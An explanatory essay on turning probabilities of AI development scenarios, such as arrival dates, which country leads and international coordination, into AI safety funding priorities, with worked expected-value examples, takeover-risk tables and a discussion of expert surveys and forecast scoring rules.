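# Using probabilities of AI development scenarios to choose safety priorities

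## What does it mean to bet on an AI scenario?

People who work on AI safety try to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from doing catastrophic harm. Their money and staff are limited, and much of what they could do would be useful only if AI develops in a particular way. Some projects help only if very capable systems arrive within a few years. Others need a decade to do any good, matter mainly if China overtakes the United States, or depend on governments agreeing to slow AI development. One way to choose among them is to put a probability on each of these futures and weight the projects accordingly. This is ordinary decision theory, but it is hard to apply here because nobody has watched a technology of this kind arrive before, and well-informed people disagree by decades about when very capable systems will arrive.

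A funder might have to choose between two grants. One would pay a small team to write emergency plans for today's leading AI companies, setting out what a company should do, with the safety techniques it already has, if its systems become dangerous. The other would train university students, in the hope that some of them hold influential posts in ten years' time. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note, considers three dates by which AI systems might do all the work of AI research and development: the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. At the end of 2027, the emergency plans would still fit the companies and their techniques, but the students would be in class or in their first jobs. By 2045, the plans would be obsolete, and the students would have had nearly two decades to advance in their careers. The funder therefore cannot rank the two grants without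 some view about when AI systems will be able to do this work.

### Timing, leadership and coordination

Here, a scenario is a course of AI development defined by a few variables. Three of these variables recur in almost every discussion of strategy. The first is timing, which is the variable in the funder's problem, and it affects decisions beyond training programmes. The Forethought researchers point out, for example, that backing candidates for state or junior national office makes more sense if AI comes late, because politicians need years to move from those offices to more powerful ones.

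The second variable is which company leads in AI, and in which country. A community of AI safety researchers in China would take a long time to build and would matter most if a Chinese developer took the lead. By contrast, a donor who holds shares in today's leading AI companies will have more to give if those companies stay ahead, and less if the market crashes or a rival overtakes them.

The third is coordination, meaning that companies or states agree to slow, pause or jointly limit AI development, and keep to the agreement. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts plans against misaligned AI (systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend) by the political will each one needs. Plan A assumes strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Under Plan C, a leading company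 has only its lead of two to nine months over its rivals, and under Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power. A research programme that needs eight undisturbed years could be very valuable under Plan A and almost worthless under Plan C. Simple precautions that a handful of employees can install remain useful even when nobody else cooperates.

These variables affect one another. In *AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the American and Chinese governments intervene, delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Coordination determines timing in that scenario, and timing in turn affects leadership, since a longer wait gives China more time to build its own chip industry.

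Three dates, two leading countries and a yes or no on coordination already make twelve scenarios, and more variables quickly make the list unmanageable. Convergence Analysis, a research group that advocates scenario planning for AI, describes one academic study with 14 variables whose values combine into 15,116,544 scenarios. Another study had 486 scenarios and mostly examined one variable at a time, which can miss how variables interact. For example, a planner might prefer late AI to early AI, and easily controlled AI to uncontrollable AI, but still prefer early AI if control turns out to be easy. Keeping to three variables is a similar compromise, because it leaves out factors as important as the technical difficulty of making AI safe.

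### The vocabulary of probability

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Someone with a credence of 30% that China will lead thinks this is about as likely as drawing a red ball from a bag of three red balls and seven white ones. Two people can have different credences in the same claim without either making an arithmetic mistake, because they have seen different evidence or interpreted it differently.

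Predicting when something will happen requires a probability distribution, which divides 100% among all the possible dates, rather than a single credence. People in this field call such a distribution "timelines". Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has published one for the arrival of AI that can match or beat the best human experts at almost every kind of mental work. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord divides the early 2026 version by American presidential terms: 28% for the present term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after, and 24% for everything later.

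Forecasters commonly summarize the whole distribution with three figures. The mode is the single most likely year, which for Kokotajlo was 2028. The median is the date by which the event has an even chance of having happened, and his was 2030. The 80% interval leaves 10% of the probability before it and 10% after it, and his ran from 2027 to some time beyond 2050. The mode comes before the median because the distribution is lopsided. AI cannot arrive earlier than today, but it could arrive very late, and that possibility makes the median later. Kokotajlo therefore gave only a 27% chance to arrival by the end of 2028, even though it was his most likely year.

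Mixing up these figures has caused confusion. The AI Futures Project published AI 2027, its best-known scenario, in April 2025 and named it after an early year that its writers found plausible. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) criticizes the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and other newspapers for then comparing the old mode with new figures based on medians. Some also implied that the group had been confident of 2027, which it never was. Kokotajlo's median estimate for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, a smaller delay than a reader would infer by counting from 2027. In the Forethought essay, Ord concludes that one number is a poor summary of so wide a distribution. Most people who hear "four years" will understand something like three to five.

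A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. In a rough calculation attached to the Forethought note, one estimator gave the United States a 95% chance of beating China to AGI on the 2027 timeline, 80% on the 2035 one and 50% on the 2045 one. To get from these to an overall chance, the funder needs credences about timing as well. Say, purely for illustration, that they are 40%, 40% and 20%. The overall chance of an American lead is then

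0.40 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.80.

The probability depends on which of the two claims is assumed to be true. On the same figures, China has a 5% chance of leading if AI comes in 2027. If we instead assume that China leads, the chance that AI comes in 2027 is 0.02 divided by 0.20, or 10%.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, if a forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of a hundred events, about seventy should happen. One surprise proves little, since events with a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten. A well-calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. A weather forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning will be well calibrated, but won't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella that day. The greater problem for AI is a lack of cases. In *Artificial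 General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published by the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts to check forecasters against, and that a good record on short-term, well-defined questions may not carry over to long-term, vague ones.

To calculate an expected value, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. Ord applies this to writing a book, which he estimates takes about five years to have much effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five. If the book is worth 100 units when it has its effect before transformative AI arrives and nothing otherwise, its expected value is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80. No outcome yields 80 units, but the figure allows the book to be compared with other projects. By this measure, a quick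 project certain to yield 60 units is worse than the book, and one certain to yield 90 is better. The funder's two grants should be compared in the same way, using a value for each grant in each scenario.

### Forecasts, scenarios and bets

A forecast gives the probability that something will happen, while a scenario describes what it would be like if it did. A good scenario may be very improbable. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explains that he and his co-authors tried to choose the most likely course on large questions, such as timing and government involvement, but had to fill in many details they knew were individually unlikely, including the AI systems' particular goals. A story with ten independent details, each 70% likely, has less than a 3% chance of being right in all of them. Readers tend to find a story more believable as it gets more detailed,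 even though each added detail can only lower its probability.

Some scenarios describe what their writers want to happen rather than what they predict. The AI Futures Project presents *AI 2040* as a recommendation, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls it a wish list. Its ten-year delay is therefore not the group's forecast. The scenario can still guide a decision, because planners can use it to ask what they would wish they had prepared if governments did cooperate.

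To bet is to act in a way that brings a benefit only if a particular outcome occurs. People in this field use the word in two senses. The first is staking money, as when two people wager on whether AI will pass some test by 2030, or a trader buys a contract that pays out if it does. The second is committing effort, a career or a policy to a future that may not come. Buying shares in an AI company to fund later safety work has elements of both.

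Betting money on an outcome at even odds usually makes sense only if you think it is more likely than not. But it can make sense to put effort into preparing for an outcome with a 10% chance, if work done now would make an unusually large difference in that case. A researcher who spends all year on emergency plans for 2027 may therefore well expect AI to come later. Effort can also change the odds, as when campaigners make an international agreement more likely, whereas a private wager normally doesn't affect the outcome.

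In *What if the timelines are correct?*, Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, lists "no regret" measures that would be useful whether powerful AI arrives in 2030, 2035 or 2040, including independent testing of AI systems and government monitoring of AI's economic effects. He doubts that they would be enough if it arrived by 2027. Adopting the stronger measures he considers, such as compulsory outside testing before release or security so strict that it makes life in the laboratories unpleasant, would be a bet that people would probably regret if powerful AI came late. The measures would have slowed useful work, and the resentment could make later precautions harder to win. That regret would not show that the decision was wrong when people made it, just as a householder whose home never burns down still had good reason to buy insurance.

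Anthropic's existence is a bet in the same sense. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), the document that sets out the character Anthropic wants its AI models to have, describes the company's strategy as "a calculated bet". The reasoning is that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier. If restraint by leading companies could instead have delayed the technology substantially, the strategy loses much of its justification, and Anthropic's presence as one more strong competitor may itself make restraint less likely.

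### Naming the milestone

These probabilities have no meaning until the predicted event is defined. AGI (artificial general intelligence) has no agreed definition. Sarma and colleagues collect several, ranging from systems that can do most economically valuable work to systems that match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. They also separate three stages that forecasters often conflate. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. It then spreads into ordinary products and workplaces, and finally it measurably changes the economy or the balance of power. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. Software spreads much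 faster than electric motors, so the delay for AI may be shorter, but there is no reason to assume it will be zero.

In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. A machine that could do every task better than people could presumably do every job, so the difference in meaning is unlikely to explain the whole 69-year gap, and some of it must come from how the survey asked the questions. A funder who took 2047 from one report and 2116 from another would see what looked like a large disagreement between forecasters, even though both dates came from the same group of respondents.

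The useful milestone for planning is the point after which the plan stops working. Ord therefore uses transformative AI, which he defines as AI capable enough to change civilisation. Such an AI might be able to take over from humanity if it were misaligned, for example, or might have doubled the world's rate of technological progress. He argues that most plans need to produce results before then. His median date is 2038, later than Kokotajlo's 2030, but they are forecasting different events, so the gap doesn't measure how much they disagree.

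The funder may even need two milestones. Emergency plans for AI companies have to be ready before AI systems take over the companies' research, because after that events may move too fast for anyone to draft new ones. The students need more time, and their training keeps its value for as long as people in senior posts can influence what happens. That influence could end soon after AI research is automated, or many years later.

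## How does a probability turn into a safety priority?

Leverage is the amount of good that an effort, such as one of the funder's two grants, does if a particular scenario comes about. The value of a strategy is then its expected value across all the scenarios:

value of strategy = sum of (probability of scenario × leverage of strategy in that scenario)

The unit of leverage doesn't matter as long as it is the same throughout. A common choice is percentage points of risk, so a strategy with a leverage of 1.0 in a scenario lowers the chance of catastrophe in that scenario by one percentage point, say from 20% to 19%.

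In an invented example, strategy A, which resembles the emergency plans, does most of its good if AI arrives early, and strategy B, which resembles the student training, does most if AI arrives late.

| | Early | Middle | Late | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 40% | 35% | 25% | |
| Leverage of strategy A | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.565 |
| Leverage of strategy B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.550 |

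The total for A is 0.40 × 1.0 + 0.35 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.565, and the same calculation for B gives 0.55, so A ranks slightly higher. If the funder moves ten percentage points of probability from early to late arrival, A falls to 0.475 and B rises to 0.66.

If the middle scenario stays at 35% and early arrival has probability p, late arrival has probability 0.65 − p. A then scores 0.205 + 0.9p and B scores 0.99 − 1.1p, so the ranking changes when p is 0.3925, or about 39%. A funder who gives early arrival 40% should choose A, and one who gives it 38% should choose B. Hardly anyone can tell whether their own credence is 38% or 40%, but a mistake this close to the threshold makes little difference. Choosing A at 38% gives up only 0.025 points of risk reduction, compared with 0.185 at 30%.

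Small changes in leverage can also reverse the ranking. If A's leverage under early arrival is 0.95 instead of 1.0, its total drops to 0.545, below B's. Real estimates of leverage are uncertain by much more than 0.05.

Some planners avoid the sum by choosing one date and preparing for it. In this example, the median arrival date falls in the middle scenario, where B beats A by 0.6 to 0.4. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, tentatively suggests planning for the 30th percentile instead, the date by which there is a 30% chance that AI has arrived. That date falls in the early scenario, where A beats B by ten to one. The two shortcuts therefore favor opposite options by clear margins, even though the full sum is almost a tie. Delaney calls the suggestion very simplistic and accepts that, in theory, people should weigh their impact across all timelines by likelihood.

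The sum also always favours giving all the money to the strategy with the higher score. But each extra dollar usually does less good than the one before, so a funder may still want to pay for both.

### Risky scenarios and changeable odds

A scenario can account for most of the danger without being the best one to work on. Charbel Raphael posted a table on the AI Alignment Forum that multiplies the probability of each of Greenblatt's plans by the risk of AI takeover under that plan. The table includes Plan E, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort to reduce the risk.

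| | Probability | Takeover risk | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 5% | 7% | 0.35 points |
| Plan B | 10% | 13% | 1.30 points |
| Plan C | 25% | 20% | 5.00 points |
| Plan D | 45% | 45% | 20.25 points |
| Plan E | 15% | 75% | 11.25 points |

The contributions add up to a 38.15% chance of takeover, and Plan D accounts for more than half of it. That share alone doesn't justify giving Plan D half of all effort, because the ranking of projects depends on how much each can lower the risk, which the table doesn't show. Suppose one project could lower the risk under Plan D from 45% to 44%, and another could lower the risk under Plan E from 75% to 72%. Both would cut the total by 0.45 percentage points, although Plan E contributes little more than half as much risk as Plan D.

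The same figures expose a gap in the simple rule, which treats the probabilities as fixed. A political campaign might leave the risk within every scenario unchanged but make a better scenario more likely. Takeover risk is 25 points lower under Plan C than under Plan D, so a campaign that moved four points of probability from D to C would cut the total by one point. The simple rule would give this campaign a score of zero. To include it, we need the probability of each scenario given that the strategy goes ahead:

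expected value = sum of (probability of scenario given the strategy × value of the outcome in that scenario)

The strategy's value is this sum minus the same sum for doing nothing. When a strategy cannot affect which scenario happens, this gives the same answer as the simple rule.

### What is a point of takeover risk worth?

So far, one point of risk has counted the same in every scenario. William MacAskill and Mia Taylor question this in their January 2026 Forethought note on short timelines. Humanity might avoid an AI takeover and still end up with a poor future, for instance under a permanent dictatorship. Preventing a takeover is therefore worth more in scenarios where people would use their freedom well.

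They therefore divide leverage into two kinds. Takeover impact is the good done by making a takeover less likely. Trajectory impact is the good done by improving the future that follows if no takeover happens, for example by preventing a coup carried out with AI. A footnote in the newsletter version, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, gives the formula. Let P be the chance of avoiding takeover and K the value of the future if humanity avoids it, on a scale where 0 is the value of a future after takeover and 1 is the best achievable future. The subscript b marks the baseline and x marks the result of the best available action. For a given arrival date, the gain is

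(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

The term before the plus sign is takeover impact, and the term after it is trajectory impact. Their sum is PₓKₓ − P_bK_b, the total change in expected value.

Suppose the chance of avoiding takeover is 80% and the value of the future if we avoid it is 0.21. Raising the chance to 81% adds 0.01 × 0.21 = 0.0021 to the expected value. Raising the value to 0.22 instead adds 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.008. Trajectory work, which aims to raise that value, does more good per point in this example, although raising the value by 0.01 may be much harder than reducing takeover risk by one percentage point.

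The next step is to estimate K for each arrival date. MacAskill and Taylor assume that almost all the expected value lies in the chance of reaching a near-best future, and that any one of several failures would make such a future very unlikely. K is then the probability of avoiding all these failures. They estimate the probability of success at each step assuming success at every earlier step, so the probabilities can be multiplied even though the failures affect one another. The two made separate estimates, and each cell below lists Taylor's first.

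| Probability of | 2027 arrival | 2035 arrival | 2045 arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Empowering people with good enough values | 57% / 16.0% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
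| Resulting value of the future | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Extreme concentration of power means that fewer than twenty people control nearly all the world's resources. The other catastrophes are chiefly wars and engineered pandemics. Values are good enough if they would lead to a near-best future after sufficient reflection. Reflection fails if people fix their values too early or lose them to manipulation. Bargaining fails if people with different values cannot strike deals that suit them all. The calculation also includes the chance of a near-best future if all of this goes well. MacAskill and Taylor set that chance to 1 for every date because they had no strong view on how it varies.

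Taylor's figures give 0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 = 0.21 for a 2027 arrival and 0.27 for 2035, a ratio of 1.29. MacAskill's ratio is 1.54. If a person could cut takeover risk by one point given a 2035 arrival, a 2027 arrival would offer more leverage only if they could cut the risk by more than 1.29 points in that case, or 1.54 on MacAskill's figures.

These ratios don't include the probability of each date, which the funder has to account for before using them to make a decision. If the funder thinks arrival in 2035 is twice as likely as arrival in 2027, the thresholds double to about 2.6 and 3.1 points.

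Arrival in 2035 also ranks above arrival in 2045, by a factor of 1.93 for Taylor and 1.58 for MacAskill. Taylor's figure seems to contain an error, because her four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not 0.14. Correcting it lowers her ratio to about 1.75 but doesn't change the order of the three dates.

### How firm are the ratios?

MacAskill and Taylor describe their method as a back-of-the-envelope calculation with assumptions that are too strong. They had expected later arrival to go with a better future, and changed their minds partly because the exercise led them to give more weight to the chance that China would lead. They warn that a slightly different model, or estimates made "on a different day", could easily have ranked 2027 first. They think the important result is the conceptual point that people who work on takeover risk should also consider how good the future would be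 without a takeover.

The table supports their caution. Together, concentration of power and other catastrophes make a 2035 arrival worth only about 4% more than a 2027 one on Taylor's figures and 6% more on MacAskill's. Almost all the rest of the advantage comes from the rows on values and reflection. Taylor describes her figures in both rows as "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is particularly unsure about reflection. Taylor's probabilities for power, values and reflection differ between 2027 and 2035 by four, eight and five points. If she had given both years the same probabilities in those three rows, the advantage would have vanished.

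Multiplication also compounds small errors. If each of the four factors for one date is 10% too high, their product is 46% too high, which is more than the gap between Taylor's values for 2027 and 2035. Errors that affect both dates equally cancel out in the ratios, so the ratios are more trustworthy than the separate values. But someone who is too hopeful about 2035 may not be equally hopeful about 2027.

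Taylor's value of 0.21 for 2027 is nearly five times MacAskill's 0.044, mainly because MacAskill gives some weight to the idea that only a narrow set of values is good enough. This difference hardly affects which date each of them favours, but it does affect which kind of work looks best. Cutting takeover risk for 2027 by one percentage point is worth 0.0021 on Taylor's figures and 0.00044 on MacAskill's. If the chance of avoiding takeover is 80%, raising the value of the future by 0.01 is worth 0.008 on either set of figures. MacAskill's figures therefore make a much stronger case for trajectory work, provided that it can raise the value by that much.

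The ratios also don't apply to trajectory work, whose value depends on the chance of avoiding takeover. MacAskill and Taylor think this chance is higher if AI arrives later, but they don't estimate it for each date. They tentatively advise people who do trajectory work to focus on scenarios where AI arrives late. For takeover work, they think early arrival dates probably suit people who can start immediately, and dates nearer 2035 suit funders, but this conclusion depends on contested arguments about leverage.

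### Counting decisions instead of arrival dates

Most timelines give the date when AI will reach some level of ability. Multiplier's *Timelines to what?*, an essay on career planning, proposes asking instead when people will make the decisions that most affect how AI turns out. Some of these decisions have probably already been made, and others will come after AI systems can do all AI research. Work can therefore still be useful after AI reaches a given milestone.

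The essay's example is a student considering a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028. The degree would make the student 40% more effective in each later year through 2036. If the student plans around a single date for transformative AI, the end of 2033, starting work at once gives seven years at normal effectiveness. Taking the degree gives five years at 1.4 times normal effectiveness, which is also worth seven normal years, so the options are equal. If the student instead uses a full distribution of arrival dates, the degree is only slightly better.

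The next refinement uses rough figures that Greenblatt endorsed in conversation. He placed 15% of "decision importance" before 2029, 25% in 2029 to 2032, 20% in 2033 to 2036 and 40% after 2036. These dates are later than his forecasts of AI capabilities, which the essay gives as a 25% chance of fully automated AI research by September 2028 and 50% by March 2031. If the student goes straight to work, they can influence decisions worth 15 + 25 + 20 = 60. If they take the degree, they miss the first 15 but have 1.4 times the effect on the other 45, which gives 63, so the degree again comes out ahead.

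The last step adjusts for leverage. The essay counts work before 2029 three times as heavily as work in 2029 to 2036, and work after 2036 one third as heavily, on the grounds that early work is more neglected and easier to aim. With the two middle periods combined, the shares of 15, 45 and 40 become

15 × 3 = 45, 45 × 1 = 45, 40 × ⅓ = 13.3

These add up to 103.3. Dividing each by the total gives about 44% before 2029, 44% in 2029 to 2036 and 13% later. On this scale, going straight to work scores about 87 and taking the degree about 61, so the degree is now the much worse option.

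The multipliers changed the answer, and they have very little behind them. The essay took them from the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey from 2024, and concedes that they may be "totally wrong". Changing them has a large effect:

| Inputs | Before 2029 | 2029–2036 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's shares, no multipliers | 15% | 45% | 40% |
| Multipliers of 3, 1 and ⅓ | 44% | 44% | 13% |
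| Weaker multipliers of 1.5, 1 and ⅔ | 24% | 48% | 28% |
| Multipliers of 3, 1 and ⅓, with the early share doubled to 30% | 65% | 27% | 8% |

Halving the early multiplier and doubling the late one lowers the early period's weight by 20 points. Doubling Greenblatt's early share, and shrinking the other shares in proportion, raises it by 21 points.

The calculation also has a flaw that better numbers would not fix. The multiplier of three is for worlds in which AI comes early, but the essay applies it to decisions that people make early. If AI systems take over AI research in late 2028, many of the most important decisions will probably fall in 2029 or 2030. The arguments about neglect and aim would also apply to preparing for them, yet the calculation gives those later decisions a multiplier of one. A consistent version would estimate, for each arrival date, when the decisions fall and how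 much a person could influence them.

### The forecasts of November 2026

Greenblatt's figures are also out of date. The essay was in circulation by June 2026, and several forecasters have since brought their dates forward. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 10 November 2026) forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had put the chance that it would arrive before 2029 at 50%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, considers the change a move in the right direction but still puts the chance of arrival in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

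When forecasts of AI's abilities change, the importance of decisions in a given period doesn't necessarily change by the same amount. Greenblatt gave a 25% chance of automated AI research by September 2028 but assigned only 15% of the total importance of decisions to the period before 2029, since many choices would still come afterwards. He would presumably assign that period a larger share now, but the November forecasts don't show how much larger.

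Leverage may have changed as well. If the new forecasts persuade governments and companies to take early arrival seriously, work on it becomes less neglected, and each additional person adds less. Suppose the probability of early arrival doubled to 30% while the leverage multiplier for that period fell from 3 to 1.5. The early period would then have 48% of the weight, only slightly more than the 44% it had before. Someone who revised only the probability would get 65% and might move far too much money.

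Large revisions like this are common. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt reported an earlier increase, from about 15% to just under 30%, in his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028. He described his guesses as "pretty reflectively unstable". The multipliers in the career essay differ by a factor of nine between the early and late periods, so an error in them could easily matter as much as a doubling of the probability.

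### Why leverage gets less study

Delaney observes that the likelihood of different timelines has had far more attention than the impact people can have in each, and the work behind the estimates supports this. Lifland and colleagues forecast the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher by comparing several extrapolations with a detailed model of AI progress, and then examined why the model had been wrong. The estimates of impact, by contrast, come from two people's guesses and a repurposed survey.

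An estimate of leverage may never be proved right or wrong, unlike a forecast of a date. If AI arrives in 2028, nobody will find out what training students would have achieved by 2045, and it will be hard to tell how much worse things would have gone without emergency plans. Leverage also depends on who is acting, so an experienced researcher and a first-year student need different estimates of it, even though every funder can use the same forecast of AI progress.

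Neglecting leverage matters more when strategies do very different amounts of good, as they often do. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord points out that a person's best option is often several times better than the next best. By comparison, the book in that essay's example loses only a fifth of its value to the risk of coming too late. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines.

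A reader of Delaney's essay suggested a table with projects as rows, arrival dates as columns and a rough estimate of leverage in each cell, even if only high, medium or low. This would at least make people state their guesses about leverage as openly as their probabilities. Exact entries are often unnecessary, because a decision may depend only on whether leverage is above or below a threshold. On Greenblatt's original shares, the master's degree is the better choice only if work before 2029 has less than 1.2 times the leverage of work in 2029 to 2036, so the student doesn't need to know whether the true figure is two or three.

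## How are probabilities drawn from experts, forecasters and models?

To get probabilities for the weighting, the funder can ask people who build AI, ask people with a good record of forecasting other events, or use a model of AI progress. Each method gives many different answers, and someone has to choose how to combine them into one number.

### Surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known survey. The team ran it in October 2023, so its forecast dates are now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how such surveys work. They looked for everyone who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, reached about 18,500 of them by email and offered each $50 to take part. They kept the invitation vague about the subject so that it would not attract mainly people with strong views on it. About 15%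 (2,778 people) replied. Only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when AI will become smarter than humans, so enthusiasts did not dominate the sample, but many respondents probably answered quickly.

Few people could draw a whole probability distribution in a questionnaire, so each respondent supplied three points on one. Half of them estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that AI could do a given thing. The other half estimated the chance that AI could do it within 10, 20 and 40 years. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, then averaged the probabilities from all the curves for each year. If one person gives an 80% chance by 2047 and another gives 20%, the average for that year is 50%, which is neither person's estimate.

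Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the curves do not always fit respondents' answers, because the type the team used can match two points exactly but not three. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. However, such errors have little effect on the average, and more flexible curves gave almost the same combined result.

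### Why did one survey give both 2047 and 2116?

Wording had a much larger effect. Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked another 774 when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation, which they called full automation of labour. They told both groups to consider what would be feasible, not what companies would adopt. The medians were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

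Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so a difference between the two groups of people is unlikely to explain the 69-year gap. The gap also exceeded sixty years in their 2016 and 2022 surveys. They do not know the reason, but they mention two differences between the questions. Only the people who answered about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people who answered about occupations first had to estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for all jobs.

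Even with the same definition, it mattered whether respondents filled in dates or probabilities. Adamczewski lists the median answers before any curve-fitting:

| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| In how many years will there be a 50% chance for every task? | 20 years |
| How likely is it for every task within 20 years? | 30% |
| How likely is it for every task within 40 years? | 50% |
| In how many years will there be a 50% chance for every occupation? | 70 years |
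| How likely is it for every occupation within 50 years? | 10% |

If the wording made no difference, the answer to the second question would be 50%. After curve-fitting, the answers from people who filled in dates implied a 50% chance of AI being able to do every task within 17 years, while the answers from those who filled in probabilities implied 34 years. This 17-year gap is slightly larger than the ten to 15 years that Sarma and colleagues give as the usual size of such effects. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups' answers.

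Adamczewski treats tasks and occupations as two wordings of one question and merges the answers, which gives a 20% chance of automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He does this partly because readers who see two separate results can pick the one that fits what they already believe. Of seven academic articles he found that cited either result, six gave only the date for tasks. He gives two dates instead of one to show that the forecast is a distribution, but the range doesn't show how much the respondents disagreed. A quarter of them put the chance of automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. A funder who agreed with the first quarter would probably pay for the student training, while one who agreed with the second might well prefer the emergency plans.

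### Rewarding forecasters for honesty

Survey respondents get $50 whether they are right or wrong. Forecasting tournaments reward accuracy, but a badly chosen reward will encourage people to exaggerate.

Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 30% chance, and the penalty is the distance between their forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Reporting 30% gives an expected penalty of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. Reporting 0% lowers it to 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.30, so the forecaster does best by claiming a certainty they don't have.

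The Brier score, the most common rule, squares the distance. The honest answer of 30% then has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, compared with 0.30 for saying 0% and 0.25 for saying 50%. In general, someone whose credence is q and who reports p expects a penalty of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is smallest when p equals q, so an honest forecast has the best expected score. The logarithmic score has the same property. Its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, which is much larger for confident mistakes. If an event happens after one person gave it 1% and another 0.1%, their Brier penalties are 0.980 and 0.998, while their logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 6.9. Neither rule guarantees honesty if only the winner gets a prize, because an extreme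 forecast may be the best way to stand out.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament on threats to humanity's survival. The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The superforecasters had done exceptionally well in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. Participants made forecasts alone and then in teams, where they explained their reasoning and tried to change each other's minds, but their forecasts did not converge. According to Grace and colleagues, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave it 3%.

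No scoring rule can settle a disagreement like this in time to be useful. The forecasts can be scored only if humanity survives to 2100, and the Brier penalty would then be 0.0009 for the experts' figure and about 0.00001 for the superforecasters', a tiny difference.

### Questions that nobody can score in time

Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes. The simplest is to score the same people on short-term questions and hope that their skill carries over to long-term ones. Another is to reward forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will answer, which the tournament did for its long-term questions. A forecaster who expects the others to weigh the evidence carefully has a reason to do so too, since that is the best way to predict their answers. But this method discourages people from using evidence that the others lack. Someone who believes the probability is 20% but expects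 the group's median to be 3% will score best by answering 3%. The organisers can reduce this problem by asking for people's own credences separately, but they can't reward those in the same way.

A panel can also judge the outcome later. The institute is doing this in its current project, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). About once a month, 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy answer a new set of questions, as do 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. For one early question, participants read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. On average, the experts predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress.

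The institute first reported the 23% figure as the chance of rapid progress, but corrected the wording after critics objected. One expert might give rapid progress a 23% chance and expect everyone to recognise it if it comes. Another might be sure that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. Both would answer 23%, so a funder cannot use that figure as the probability of the rapid scenario.

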